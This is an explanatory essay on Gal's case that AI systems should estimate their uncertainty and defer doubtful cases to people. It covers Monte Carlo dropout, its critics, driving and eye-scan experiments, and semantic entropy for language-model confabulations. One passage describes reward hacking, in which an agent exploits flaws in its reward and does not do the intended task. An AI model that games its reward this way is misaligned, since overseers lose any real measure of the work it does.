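# Yarin Gal's argument that safe AI systems must know when they do not know

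## The argument and the method Gal first offered for it

Yarin Gal is a professor of machine learning at the University of Oxford, where he leads the research group Oxford Applied and Theoretical Machine Learning (OATML). He also advises the British government on AI security. His OATML profile page, *Yarin Gal*, credits him with early work on tools that show users when the tools are "guessing at random".

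Those tools were built for neural networks, which are long formulas with many adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers train a network on examples with known answers, changing the weights until the outputs come close to those answers. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the network returns an output for any input, familiar or not. Gal argues that where mistakes have serious consequences, the system should also estimate how uncertain it is, and doubtful cases should go to a person or a better system, which is called deferral.

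### From the poster to the thesis

The argument appears in brief on a 2015 poster, *What my deep model doesn't know*, by Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani, his doctoral supervisor at Cambridge. The poster lists several uses for an uncertainty estimate, and the entry for critical systems reads "pass data to a human to decide". It also gives the example that Gal kept using for years, in which a model is trained to recognise dog breeds and "someone will try to classify a cat". The full paper behind the poster, *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015), names two places where a person might take over, a post office that sorts letters by zip code and a nuclear power plant.

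Gal finished his doctoral thesis in October 2016 and updated it the following June. His post announcing it, *Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2016), lists the discussion of AI safety among the new parts. That discussion is in the first chapter, *The Importance of Knowing What We Don’t Know*, which imagines a website that identifies a dog's breed from a photo and a visitor who submits a photo of a cat. The cat photo is an out-of-distribution input, meaning one of a kind absent from the model's training data. Gal would like the website to return an answer anyway, with a warning that the photo lies outside what the model learned from. He then turns to higher-stakes settings.

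One of Gal's examples is a physician who relies on an expert's reading of a scan. If the expert uses an automated cancer detector and the scan contains a structure new to the detector, its unreasonable suggestion may sway the expert. A confidence estimate would help the expert recognize when to disregard it. Another example is a self-driving car in which image-recognition components feed a set of driving rules, so an early mistake can affect the steering. Gal cites the fatal 2016 crash in which an assisted-driving system did not distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky, and suggests that a component aware of its uncertainty could have alerted the driver. His last examples are critical infrastructure and high-frequency trading. Gal notes that engineers can formally verify a rule-based program before release but cannot do this for a learned one, so he proposes treating uncertain outputs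 as special cases.

The argument behind these scenarios has four premises:

1. Inputs unlike the training data will arrive once a system is in use.
2. An ordinary network gives no reliable sign of them.
3. It is possible to estimate the network's uncertainty.
4. Someone, or some other system, is better placed to take the uncertain cases.

The second premise needs explanation because classifiers do output something that looks like confidence. A classifier computes a raw score for each class and turns the scores into probabilities with a function called softmax, which exponentiates each score and divides the result by the sum of the exponentials. With two classes, a lead of 2 in the raw score becomes a probability of 88%, and a lead of 20 becomes more than 99.9999%. In many networks the raw scores keep growing as the input moves away from the training data, so the probability can approach certainty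 on inputs unlike anything the network has seen. Gal and Ghahramani illustrate this with a sketch in which a point far from the data receives probability 1. The sketch shows that softmax scores can fail on strange inputs, but not how often they do, and they may still be a usable warning on many ordinary inputs.

Gal spends most of the thesis on the third premise and takes the fourth largely for granted. The chapter has no data on how well the physician or the driver does with the cases they receive, and the scenarios differ a good deal in this respect. A radiologist can look at a scan again tomorrow. A driver has perhaps a few seconds, and no human can review a high-frequency trade before it executes. (Gal does mention another option, a slower and more elaborate model for the inputs on which a fast one is uncertain.)

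Gal claims only that in some of these scenarios using model uncertainty "might be key to preventing unintended behaviour". He also says that his sense of AI safety is "rather different" from the one common at the time, which concentrated on reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. Researchers in that area worried about reward hacking, in which the agent exploits a flaw in the learning process instead of doing the intended task. Gal is concerned with a model that learned from labelled examples and maps an input to the wrong output. This limits his argument, because an agent that has found a loophole in its reward may have plenty of data about that loophole and so little uncertainty that a rule for deferring uncertain cases will not catch it.

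### Monte Carlo dropout

Gal distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, such as measurements from an imprecise instrument. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge. The cat on the dog website is mainly an epistemic problem. Together they make up predictive uncertainty, the total uncertainty about an output.

Bayesian deep learning tries to measure epistemic uncertainty by treating the weights as uncertain. It starts with a probability distribution over possible weights, updates it on the data to get a "posterior" distribution, and averages the predictions of many plausible settings of the weights. These predictions agree where the data determine the answer, but can differ far from the data. Computing the exact posterior of a large network is intractable, and the approximations available in 2015 were computationally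 demanding. Gal and Ghahramani complain that some doubled the number of parameters.

Their shortcut uses dropout, which many engineers already applied in training. Dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units at each training step, which discourages the network from memorising its examples. Normally the engineer stops doing this when training ends. In Monte Carlo dropout the engineer leaves it on:

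1. Feed the new input to the trained network with a random set of units switched off, and record the output.
2. Repeat with a fresh random set each time, for T passes in all. The poster suggests ten.
3. Take the average of the outputs as the prediction and their spread as the uncertainty.

For a network that predicts a single number, with ŷₜ for the output of pass t, the predictive mean m and variance v are

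m ≈ (1/T) Σ ŷₜ

v ≈ 1/τ + (1/T) Σ ŷₜ² − m²

The term 1/τ is the variance of the noise assumed in the data, so it represents the aleatoric part. The rest of the second formula is the variance across passes, which represents the epistemic part. If five passes on one input give 9, 10, 11, 10 and 10, the mean is 10 and the variance across passes is 0.4. If five passes on another input give 2, 18, 10, 5 and 15, the mean is again 10 but the variance is 35.6. An ordinary network might output 10 for both inputs, which would hide this difference.

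Gal and Ghahramani justify the recipe by approximating the posterior with a simple distribution in which random columns of each weight matrix are set to zero. They adjust the remaining weights to bring this distribution as close as possible to the true posterior, and show that, given suitable settings, this minimises the same quantity as ordinary dropout training. A network already trained with dropout therefore contains the approximation and does not need retraining. Prediction takes T passes instead of one, though a computer can run them in parallel. The result does not establish that the approximation is good, since even the closest distribution of this simple form may be far from the true posterior.

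Gal and Ghahramani tried the method on about 200 measurements of carbon dioxide from Mauna Loa in Hawaii, using networks to extrapolate well beyond the record. For a distant point, a standard dropout network gave a clearly unreasonable value with high confidence. With Monte Carlo dropout, the same network still gave an unreasonable value, but the spread around it widened. Gal's argument requires this behaviour, because a wrong answer marked as uncertain can be passed on. The widening depended on the network's activation function, the simple non-linear step between layers. When they replaced it with TanH, which levels off at large inputs, the spread stayed bounded however far the input lay from the data.

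### Three networks look at one photo

A classifier returns probabilities rather than a single number, so variance is a less convenient measure of uncertainty. In a 2017 talk, *Bayesian Deep Learning*, Gal gave two other measures and a small example to show how they differ. In the example, three networks each classify a photo as a dog or a cat, using several dropout passes.

Predictive entropy measures total uncertainty. It is H = −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each class averaged over all passes. With logarithms to base 2, H is 0 bits when one class has all the probability and 1 bit when two classes split it evenly. Mutual information measures how much the passes disagree, and equals H minus the average entropy of the individual passes.

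| Network | Probability of "dog" in successive passes | Predictive entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always certain | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 bits | 0 − 0 = 0 bits |
| Always 50/50 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 − 1 = 0 bits |
| Flipping between certain answers | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1 bit | 1 − 0 = 1 bit |

The 50/50 network and the flipping network have the same average prediction and therefore the same predictive entropy, but they differ in mutual information. Every pass of the 50/50 network gives even odds, as might happen with a blurred photo, and this is aleatoric doubt. The flipping network gives contradictory answers under different settings of its weights, which is epistemic doubt. The difference matters for deferral because a human may do no better than the machine with a photo that is too blurred. A zero in both columns does not prove that the answer is correct, since all the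 passes may make the same mistake.

Gal also reported an experiment that used such scores to choose which handwritten digits a person should label next. With random choice, a network needed 835 labelled images to reach 5% error. Choosing by mutual information cut that to 335, and choosing by predictive entropy cut it to 355. The best result, 295, came from an even simpler score, one minus the probability of the most likely class. So the scores carry information about where a network has something to learn, but the experiment only used them to rank images.

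### When a case is worth passing on

Ranking errors and calibration are different abilities. An uncertainty score ranks errors well if it gives wrong answers higher uncertainty than right ones. Researchers usually measure this with AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right.

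Suppose that an error costs 100, a human review costs 5, and the reviewer errs 2% of the time. If the model has probability p of being wrong, keeping the case costs 100p on average. Deferring it costs 5 for the review plus an average of 2 for the reviewer's errors, or 7 in total. Deferral therefore has the lower expected cost when p exceeds 7%. If the true chance of error is 10% but the model's estimate is 3%, the case is kept, at an expected cost of 10 instead of 7.

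This can happen even when a model ranks cases well. If it understates every risk in the same proportion, reporting 3% for 10% and 6% for 20%, its ordering of cases stays the same, and so does its AUROC. Yet the 7% rule will defer only cases whose true risk is above about 23% and wrongly keep those between 7% and 23%. Conversely, a model that is wrong on a tenth of all cases and reports 10% for each is calibrated, but its scores don't help the reviewer choose which cases to look at first. A clinic that can review only fifty scans a day mostly needs ranking, but an operator who has to decide how many reviews to pay for also needs calibration, or enough labelled cases to work out what the raw scores mean.

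The 2% is also easy to underestimate, because it has to be the reviewer's error rate on the deferred cases, which are likely to be the hard ones. If the reviewer errs on 8% of them, the threshold rises from 7% to 13%.

### Does the spread shrink as data grows?

The main technical objection to Monte Carlo dropout concerns the size of the spread in the network's outputs. Ian Osband raised it in 2016, and two years later Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer stated it as a lemma in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose a network is trained with a fixed dropout rate, then trained again with every example in the dataset copied a thousand times. The average loss is the same, so the best weights and the spread are also the same. A proper posterior would have narrowed, because a thousand times as many observations are much stronger evidence. Osband and colleagues call the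 lemma "somewhat contrived", but it shows a real defect in the method, because the engineer picks the dropout rate instead of inferring it from the data.

This can make an agent explore its surroundings badly for as long as it runs. It also means that the raw spread partly reflects a chosen setting, so a deferral threshold such as 7% has no fixed meaning.

A year after Osband's objection, Gal, Hron and Kendall largely accepted it in *Concrete Dropout*, writing that the dropout rate has to fall towards zero as data accumulate. With a fixed rate, a network can reduce its epistemic uncertainty only by shrinking its weights, and a network with weights near zero cannot fit the data. They call this a "degeneracy". Until then the remedy had been to train many networks with different rates and keep the best, which takes a great deal of computation for large models.

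Gal and colleagues instead learn the rate along with the weights. They add a term to the training objective that pulls the rate towards 0.5, the most random value, and this pull weakens in proportion to the number of examples. Ordinary training needs smooth quantities, but a unit is either on or off, so they replace the switch with a continuous value between 0 and 1 that usually lands close to one end. The training procedure can then calculate which way to move the rate.

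They tested this on between 10 and 10,000 artificial data points from a straight line, with added noise of standard deviation 1. As the data grew, the epistemic uncertainty fell and the estimate of the noise approached its true value. The learned dropout rates started near 0.5 and ended between 0.2 and 0.4. They moved in the right direction, but 0.2 is still far from zero for a network trained on 10,000 points from a straight line. Osband and colleagues granted that the method improves the approximation in the limit of large data, but said there is no guarantee of how fast it improves or how close it comes to exact Bayesian inference.

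The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) still teaches Monte Carlo dropout but warns that it can misstate the predictive distribution, "especially far from the training data", which is where a photo of a cat lies for a model trained only on dogs.

### What "epistemic" means, and a newer method

Researchers now dispute the vocabulary. Many call epistemic uncertainty "reducible" and aleatoric uncertainty "irreducible". In *The Importance of Knowing What We Don’t Know*, Gal declined to use these labels because a more precise instrument reduces aleatoric uncertainty too. But he accepted that more data reduce epistemic uncertainty, and in 2017 he and Alex Kendall defined it as uncertainty "which can be explained away given enough data".

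Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that this definition conflicts with the standard measure, mutual information. In Young's construction, all the training examples come from one region, where the labels are coin flips. In a second region, every label equals a hidden bit, about which the first region contains no information. The mutual information for a label in the second region is one bit, so the measure classes all of the uncertainty as epistemic. It stays at one bit even after a million more examples from the first region, but a single example from the second reduces it to zero. Young therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data would remove and a part that only data from somewhere else would remove. The dog website's uncertainty about cats fits the second part well, because no number of extra dog photos would reduce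 it.

Young's experiments bear more directly on deferral. A common way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to train several networks separately and measure how much they disagree. Young trained eight small networks on a noisy version of the construction, where the true epistemic term was 0.368 (in natural-log units) throughout. The measured disagreement fell from 0.231 early in training to 0.00035 at the end, because all eight had converged on the same hedged answer. Calibration checks do not reveal the problem, since that answer is perfectly calibrated. A rule that defers when disagreement is high would not defer such a case, but one that defers when predictive entropy is high would, because a hedged 50/50 answer has high entropy. This seems a good reason not to base deferral on the epistemic estimate alone.

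Other researchers still use definitions close to the old one. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds of uncertainty together, describes epistemic uncertainty as ignorance of the process that generates the data, which should shrink with more training data. The thesis *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) states only that additional information can reduce it in principle. Young's proof does not apply to that weaker claim, but Young replies that systems in practice rely on the stronger one, for example when they collect more of the same data in response to high epistemic uncertainty.

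Gal has kept working on uncertainty estimates. *Richer Bayesian Last Layers with Subsampled NTK Features* (Calvo Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, improves a technique that needs little compute because it treats only the final layer of a network as uncertain. That technique understates epistemic uncertainty, because the earlier layers are uncertain too. The new method approximates how the output would change if any weight in the network moved, and includes this in the last-layer calculation without requiring more compute than the original technique. When the method uses all the training points, the resulting variance is provably never smaller than the original technique's. A faster version uses only a sample of the points, and the paper gives bounds on its error. The larger variance is not necessarily calibrated, but it makes the estimates more cautious, and under a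 fixed threshold it would send more cases to review.

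## Self-driving cars and medical scans: handing uncertain cases to a person

In *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (2017), Alex Kendall and Gal apply the argument to two recent failures. One was the fatal 2016 crash that Gal had cited in his thesis, which they blame on the system's failure to recognise a trailer. The other was an image classifier that labelled two African Americans as gorillas. Kendall and Gal argue that if both systems had assigned high uncertainty to these outputs, they might have made better decisions and probably avoided disaster.

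They do not test this, and the two cases differ. A photo service can leave a doubtful picture unlabelled with little harm and no need for a human reviewer. A car at highway speed still has to act, and a person or another system has to take over within seconds.

The paper's technical contribution is a way for a vision network to estimate the noise in each pixel of an image. For every pixel the network outputs a prediction ŷ and a number s, the logarithm of the variance it expects. If y is the correct value, training minimises

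L = ½ e⁻ˢ (y − ŷ)² + ½ s

A high variance shrinks the first term but raises the second. If the prediction is off by 3, the loss is 4.5 with a variance of 1 and about 1.6 with a variance of 9. If it is off by 0.1, the loss is 0.005 with a variance of 1 and about 1.1 with a variance of 9. The network therefore learns to predict a high variance only where it tends to make large errors, and nobody has to mark the difficult pixels by hand.

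This variance is aleatoric, and Kendall and Gal warn that it cannot identify inputs unlike the training data. In one of their street scenes, the network failed to recognise a footpath, and only the epistemic uncertainty, which they estimate with Monte Carlo dropout, rose there. A system trained on few side-on views of trailers would also need the epistemic estimate to identify such a view as unfamiliar.

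### Passing doubt from one component to the next

An estimate of one stage's uncertainty helps only if the next stage uses it. A typical self-driving system has a perception stage that identifies objects, a prediction stage that estimates how they will move, and a decision stage that steers and brakes. In 2017, McAllister, Gal and colleagues proposed in *Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that each stage should pass probabilities to the next instead of a single best guess.

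Their example is a car approaching an intersection while an oncoming car prepares to turn across its path. The perception system detects the other car but misses its flashing indicator and its position in the turning lane. Suppose cars turn 90% of the time with an indicator and 5% of the time without. If the perception system passes on only "no indicator", the prediction system predicts that the other car will go straight, with only a 5% chance of a turn. If it instead passes on a 30% chance that the indicator is flashing, the chance of a turn is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.05, or about 31%, which is ample reason to slow down.

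The example is hypothetical, and it works only if the perception system assigns uncertainty to its mistaken output. If it had assigned the indicator a 1% chance, the estimate would have been about 6%. McAllister and colleagues acknowledge that existing approximations can understate uncertainty, and that errors from several approximations may accumulate along the pipeline.

In this rescue, the car slows down by itself. The paper separately mentions a human takeover, in which an alarm sounds when the car does not know what to do and the passenger has to take control.

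### Experiments in driving simulators

In *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* (2018), Michelmore, Kwiatkowska and Gal first looked for a warning signal before simulated crashes. They trained networks to turn a camera image directly into a steering angle, using 24,496 images from a simulator in which the car drove at about 15 mph. They ran 128 dropout passes on each new image, and an ordinary desktop computer did this fast enough to keep up with the simulator's six frames per second.

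They marked 200 images by hand according to whether the predicted steering angle would keep the car on the road. When a network predicted the angle as a continuous number, the variance of its predictions separated unsafe angles from safe ones poorly, with an AUROC of 0.64. Mutual information did better, with an AUROC of 0.77, for a network that chose among 200 narrow ranges of angle.

Michelmore and colleagues then let the car drive until it crashed. In the five crashes they tabulate, mutual information peaked between 1.17 and 5.17 seconds before impact. A threshold chosen to predict a crash three seconds ahead caught 73% of crashes and raised a false alarm in 28% of normal cases. They suggest three seconds could be enough to act.

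Because crashes are rare, most of the system's alarms would be false. If ten out of 1,000 moments of driving came three seconds before a crash, then at these rates the system would catch about seven of the ten and raise 277 false alarms, so roughly one alarm in 40 would be real. Dangerous moments are much rarer than one in a hundred on a public road, so the share of real alarms there would be even smaller.

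In a follow-up, Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, connected the uncertainty to the brakes. They begin with a good illustration of why a single steering angle can mislead. A car facing an obstacle may consider swerving left and swerving right equally good, and the average of the two is to drive straight into it. So they measured confidence as the share of sampled networks whose steering angle falls close to the chosen one, and set three warnings:

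- If confidence is at least 0.7 but mutual information is high, the car slows down.
- If confidence falls below 0.7, the car slows down and alerts the operator.
- If confidence falls below 0.6, the car brakes and tells the operator to take control.

In the test, the car started 40 metres from a stationary vehicle in conditions unfamiliar to the network. Its estimated probability of staying safe was 0.00 without the warnings and 0.90 with them, each with a margin of 0.05. In the familiar setting, the car stayed safe and never stopped to request help. However, Michelmore and colleagues had chosen the thresholds after watching how uncertainty behaved as simulated cars approached the obstacle, which an engineer cannot do for a hazard nobody has thought of. The test also involved no operator, so the safety came from the car's own braking.

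The same paper shows that a good controller can become much less safe in new conditions. On a roundabout, the network with Monte Carlo dropout was the only one of three to score perfectly in the weather it had trained in. Its probability of staying safe across all the weather tested fell from 0.87 to 0.58 when the researchers added rain to the tests.

Another approach is to use uncertainty to choose a safer plan. In *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020) trained several networks to imitate a driver and used each one to score possible plans by how likely the driver would be to follow them. Suppose two networks give a swerve 9 points and a third gives it 1, while all three give a gentler manoeuvre 6. The swerve has the higher average score, 6.3 to 6, but a planner that ranks plans by their lowest score chooses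 the gentler manoeuvre, 6 to 1.

Filos and colleagues trained the networks in one simulated town and tested them on types of road that the town did not have. The table shows the share of trips in which the car reached its destination without a crash or traffic violation.

| How the planner scores each plan | Unusual turns | Hills | Roundabouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network's score | 74% | 70% | 20% |
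| Highest score from any network | 69% | 75% | 6% |
| Average score | 84% | 97.5% | 38% |
| Lowest score from any network | 87% | 87.5% | 42% |

Each type of road was tested with only 40 to 70 trips, so the smaller gaps could be due to chance. The gap on roundabouts is less likely to be, but even the best planner failed on more than half of its trips there. Filos and colleagues also recorded uncertainty four seconds before crashes, using 50 crashes for each method. Disagreement among the networks gave a useful warning, but a single network's own score did not.

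For roads the planner cannot handle, they proposed asking a human driver to take over whenever disagreement passes a threshold, and training on what the driver does. Success on the hardest roads rose as the system collected more demonstrations. The "expert" was the simulator's autopilot, the same rule-based program that had supplied the original training data. It was never distracted, so the experiment shows that the system can learn from help but gives little evidence about whether a person would provide it in time.

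### Would an alarm have prevented the 2016 crash?

The most detailed account of the crash is *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. A Tesla was travelling at 74 mph on a Florida highway with Autopilot on. Autopilot keeps the car in its lane and at a set speed or following distance. A truck coming the other way turned left across the car's path. Neither the car nor its driver braked or steered to avoid the truck, and the collision warning did not sound.

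The NTSB attributes the crash to the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on automation. It adds that Autopilot's design contributed by letting the car driver disengage from driving for long periods.

Kendall and Gal describe a perception error, whereas the NTSB found that Tesla had not designed the system to identify a truck crossing the car's path. Tesla was not unusual in this. The US road safety regulator contacted a dozen manufacturers and several suppliers, and none said that their automatic braking up to the 2016 model year was meant for crossing traffic. Both accounts may be true, but the images that investigators recovered from the car contained nothing about the crash, so they could not show how the camera had interpreted the trailer.

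The crash partly supports Gal's argument, because the car entered a situation it was not designed for and gave no warning. But an uncertainty estimate would have helped only if it had been high for the trailer and the rest of the car had responded to it. The Tesla could brake for an object it could not classify, but only if both the camera and the radar detected it. Under that rule, high uncertainty from the camera's network alone would not have been enough to make the car brake, which is the kind of problem McAllister and colleagues wanted to solve.

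The NTSB calculated that the two drivers could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see and respond to each other. An alert five seconds before impact would have been early enough if the driver needed 1.5 seconds to look up and brake, and the car then slowed by 8 metres per second every second. Under those assumptions, the car would have needed about 118 metres to stop, a distance it covered in 3.6 seconds at 74 mph. With an alert three seconds before impact, it would have reached the point of impact at about 39 mph, though the truck might have cleared the lane by then. The three-second warning from the 2018 simulator looks much less adequate at this speed, because a car covers about 99 metres in that time at 74 mph, compared with about 20 metres at 15 mph.

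It is harder to say whether the driver would have acted. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the trip, and the car detected his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of that time. The car displayed seven messages telling him to hold the wheel and followed six of them with a chime. It never sounded the second, louder chime, so he was evidently responding to the alerts. A new and urgent alarm might well have got his attention.

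But he could stop the existing alerts by touching the wheel, without looking at the road. For this reason, the NTSB considers wheel contact a poor measure of attention. It also cites research from 1993 to 2010 showing that people are poor at monitoring automation and at tasks requiring passive vigilance. If an uncertainty alarm had given false alarms as often as the one in the simulator, he would probably have learned to dismiss it too. An early and rare alarm seems likely to have improved his chances, but Kendall and Gal's "likely" is too strong for the crash as a whole.

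Automatic braking, as in the 2019 simulator experiment, would have avoided the need for an attentive driver. The NTSB recommended a simpler measure, stopping drivers from using such systems on roads the systems were not designed for. Tesla's manual said that Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, was for controlled-access highways, but this highway had ordinary intersections. Autopilot already used location and map data to determine the type of road, so it could have enforced the restriction without estimating uncertainty. Uncertainty estimates are more useful for hazards that engineers have not listed in advance.

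### Referring eye scans to a doctor

Decisions are less urgent in medical screening. The standard test case is diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that is a leading cause of blindness among working-age adults. Doctors can prevent loss of sight if they find the damage early, but grading photographs of the retina takes a lot of time.

Researchers simulate referral in three steps:

1. The network estimates the probability of disease for every scan, along with its uncertainty.
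2. They rank the scans by uncertainty and set aside a chosen share, such as the top 20%, for a doctor.
3. They measure the network's performance on the scans that remain.

If the uncertainty is informative, performance on the remaining scans should improve as the researchers set aside more of the most uncertain ones, whereas setting aside scans at random should leave it unchanged.

A group in Tübingen that did not include Gal ran an early large test. In *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection*, Leibig, Allken and colleagues (2017) trained networks with dropout on 35,126 scans from a competition on the data science site Kaggle and tested them on 53,576 others. They also used 1,200 scans from Messidor, a separate public collection. Performance is again an area under the curve, but here it measures how well the network ranks diseased scans above healthy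 ones.

| Task and test scans | No referral | 10% referred | 20% referred | 30% referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild disease or worse, Kaggle | 0.889 | 0.898 | 0.908 | 0.918 |
| Moderate disease or worse, Kaggle | 0.927 | 0.938 | 0.947 | 0.956 |
| Mild disease or worse, Messidor | 0.936 | 0.948 | 0.956 | 0.968 |
| Moderate disease or worse, Messidor | 0.955 | 0.965 | 0.973 | 0.978 |

The improvement is steady in all four rows. The uncertainty from an ordinary network's output helped less, and for mild disease it did worse than referring cases at random when the referral rate was below about 30%. This is good evidence for Gal's claim that softmax probabilities can be a poor guide to when a network is wrong, at least for these networks.

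Leibig and colleagues also ran a test similar to Gal's test of the cat on the dog website. They gave the eye-disease networks 49,101 everyday photographs, none of a retina. Average uncertainty was higher for the photographs than for the eye scans, but many real scans also had high uncertainty, so the two ranges overlapped too much to separate the photographs from the Kaggle scans reliably.

A second network was better at detecting everyday photographs. It was trained to compress the first network's internal description of a scan and then reconstruct it. Because it was trained only on retinal scans, it reconstructed the descriptions of photographs badly, and the large errors identified them. Monte Carlo dropout therefore found difficult cases of a familiar kind but was weaker at detecting unfamiliar kinds of image, which is the problem in Gal's own example.

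### Scans from another country and camera

Gal's group turned the referral test into a public benchmark. In *A Systematic Comparison of Bayesian Deep Learning Robustness in Diabetic Retinopathy Tasks*, Filos, Farquhar and colleagues (2019) trained several kinds of network on the Kaggle scans to detect moderate disease or worse, and trained nine separate versions of each kind. They tested the networks on other Kaggle scans and on scans from India, taken from a different population with different equipment.

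The table shows each network's accuracy on all scans and on the half it was most certain about. The last column, calculated from these figures, gives the share of the network's errors that fell in the referred half. Referring half the scans at random would catch 50% of the errors.

| Test scans and method | Accuracy on all scans | Accuracy on the half kept | Errors caught by referral |
|---|---|---|---|
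| Kaggle, ordinary network | 84.2% | 86.1% | 56% |
| Kaggle, Monte Carlo dropout | 84.5% | 91.3% | 72% |
| Kaggle, several dropout networks together | 85.3% | 92.4% | 74% |
| India, ordinary network | 76.5% | 77.5% | 52% |
| India, Monte Carlo dropout | 78.6% | 84.1% | 63% |
| India, several dropout networks together | 79.4% | 87.1% | 69% |

On the Indian scans, the ordinary network's confidence predicted its errors barely better than chance. Monte Carlo dropout still helped, but less than on the Kaggle scans, and combining several dropout networks worked best. With half of the Indian scans referred, Monte Carlo dropout was only about as accurate on the rest as it had been on all the Kaggle scans with no referrals.

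These networks are small and old by current standards, and their accuracies are less impressive than they look, because a program that called every scan healthy would be right for the roughly 81% of Kaggle test scans that show no moderate disease. The comparison between methods is more informative. Filos and colleagues point out that a rival technique that had beaten Monte Carlo dropout on small standard datasets did worse here, and conclude that researchers had been relying too much on easy tests.

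### The missing doctor

Both eye studies score only the scans that the network keeps. They don't penalize the network for referring a scan or measure whether the doctor gets it right. With Monte Carlo dropout on the Kaggle scans, the network keeps 50 out of 100 scans and makes about 4 errors on them. The score leaves out the other 50, on which the network would have made about 11 errors.

If the doctor reads all 50 correctly, the total is about 4 errors instead of 15 or 16. If the doctor is wrong on 10% of them, the total is about 9. At 22%, the doctor does no better than the network would have, and the clinic has paid for 50 readings without gaining accuracy.

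Leibig and colleagues found that the scans referred for high uncertainty were disproportionately those close to the border between healthy and diseased, and those from patients whose two eyes had received different diagnoses. At one threshold, patients with differing diagnoses accounted for nearly 20% of the referred scans and about 8% of those kept. Sending such cases to a doctor is sensible, but a doctor's accuracy on ordinary scans may be a poor guide to accuracy on these. The benchmarks cannot measure the difference, because they treat a specialist's grade as the correct answer.

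The doctor's time is limited too, and referring half of the Kaggle test set would mean almost 27,000 readings. Filos and colleagues suggest that a hospital could instead use uncertainty to build a priority list, and its staff could read as many scans as they have time for. Uncertain scans below the cut-off would then keep the network's diagnosis or wait.

In Gal's original medical example, an automated detector sways an expert, but neither study had a doctor read a scan alongside the network's suggestion. A warning of high uncertainty might make the doctor more careful, but the absence of a warning might make the doctor less careful when the network is confidently wrong. Measuring either effect requires an experiment with clinicians in which researchers score the final diagnosis on every scan, including those without a warning.

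## False answers from language models: measuring uncertainty over meanings

Anyone who asks a language model a question must decide, like Gal's physician, whether to trust a machine's suggestion. A language model writes one token at a time, each a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token and picks one, usually with some randomness. The resulting text can be fluent but false. People call this hallucination, though they now use the word for almost any kind of error.

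In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), including Gal, focus on confabulations. They define a confabulation as a false answer that is also arbitrary, so that it changes when someone asks the same question again. In their example, a model asked about the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes gives the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, KRAS G12D, although the instructions are identical.

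### Why the earlier method needed changing

Monte Carlo dropout works for predicting a steering angle or choosing between dog and cat, where different outputs are different answers. In text, different outputs may have the same meaning. A model can write "Paris" once and "It's Paris" the next time with no uncertainty about the capital of France.

*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced a way to measure uncertainty over meanings instead of wordings, which the 2024 paper refined. In its example, a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy over these three wordings is 0.94 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If the first two count as one answer with probability 0.9, the entropy falls to 0.33, which better reflects how little doubt there is about the fact.

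Kuhn and colleagues also stopped sampling the weights, because large models are rarely available in several versions and approximating a distribution over their weights takes too much computation. They use one model with fixed weights and get different answers from the random choice of tokens. They keep the rest of Gal's approach, which is to ask repeatedly, measure the spread of the answers with entropy, and refuse or seek help when the entropy is high.

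The drawback of this substitution is that semantic entropy, with only one setting of the weights, measures total uncertainty. Farquhar and colleagues do not try to split it into aleatoric and epistemic parts, so a request such as "Name a river in France" can get a high score simply because it has many correct answers.

### Semantic entropy step by step

1. Ask the model the same question several times. Farquhar and colleagues use ten answers.
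2. Sort the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, so is the other. A second language model makes this judgement with the question in view, since "Paris" on its own does not assert anything.
3. Compute the probability of each answer from the probabilities of its tokens, with a correction for length because longer texts are always less probable. Add these up within each group, and rescale the totals so that they sum to 1.
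4. Compute the entropy of the totals, SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c), where p(c) is the probability of meaning c.

Some companies do not reveal their models' token probabilities. For these models, Farquhar and colleagues replace step 3 with a count, so a meaning shared by three answers out of five gets a probability of 0.6. They find that this "discrete" version performs about as well, and it is simple enough to work out by hand. Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia five times and gets five differently worded answers.

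| Meanings of the five answers | Entropy over wordings | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra, five times | 1.61 nats | 0 nats |
| Canberra three times, Sydney once, Melbourne once | 1.61 nats | 0.95 nats |
| Sydney, five times | 1.61 nats | 0 nats |

The entropy over wordings is ln 5 in every row, so it cannot distinguish a confident model from an uncertain one. Semantic entropy distinguishes the first row from the second, but not from the third, where the model is wrong every time.

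Sorting answers by meaning also causes errors. In one case, the sorting step put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in different groups, so the model appeared uncertain about a date it had right. In another, it treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as equivalent, although the question was which of them encephalitis inflames.

### Results on trivia, biology and arithmetic

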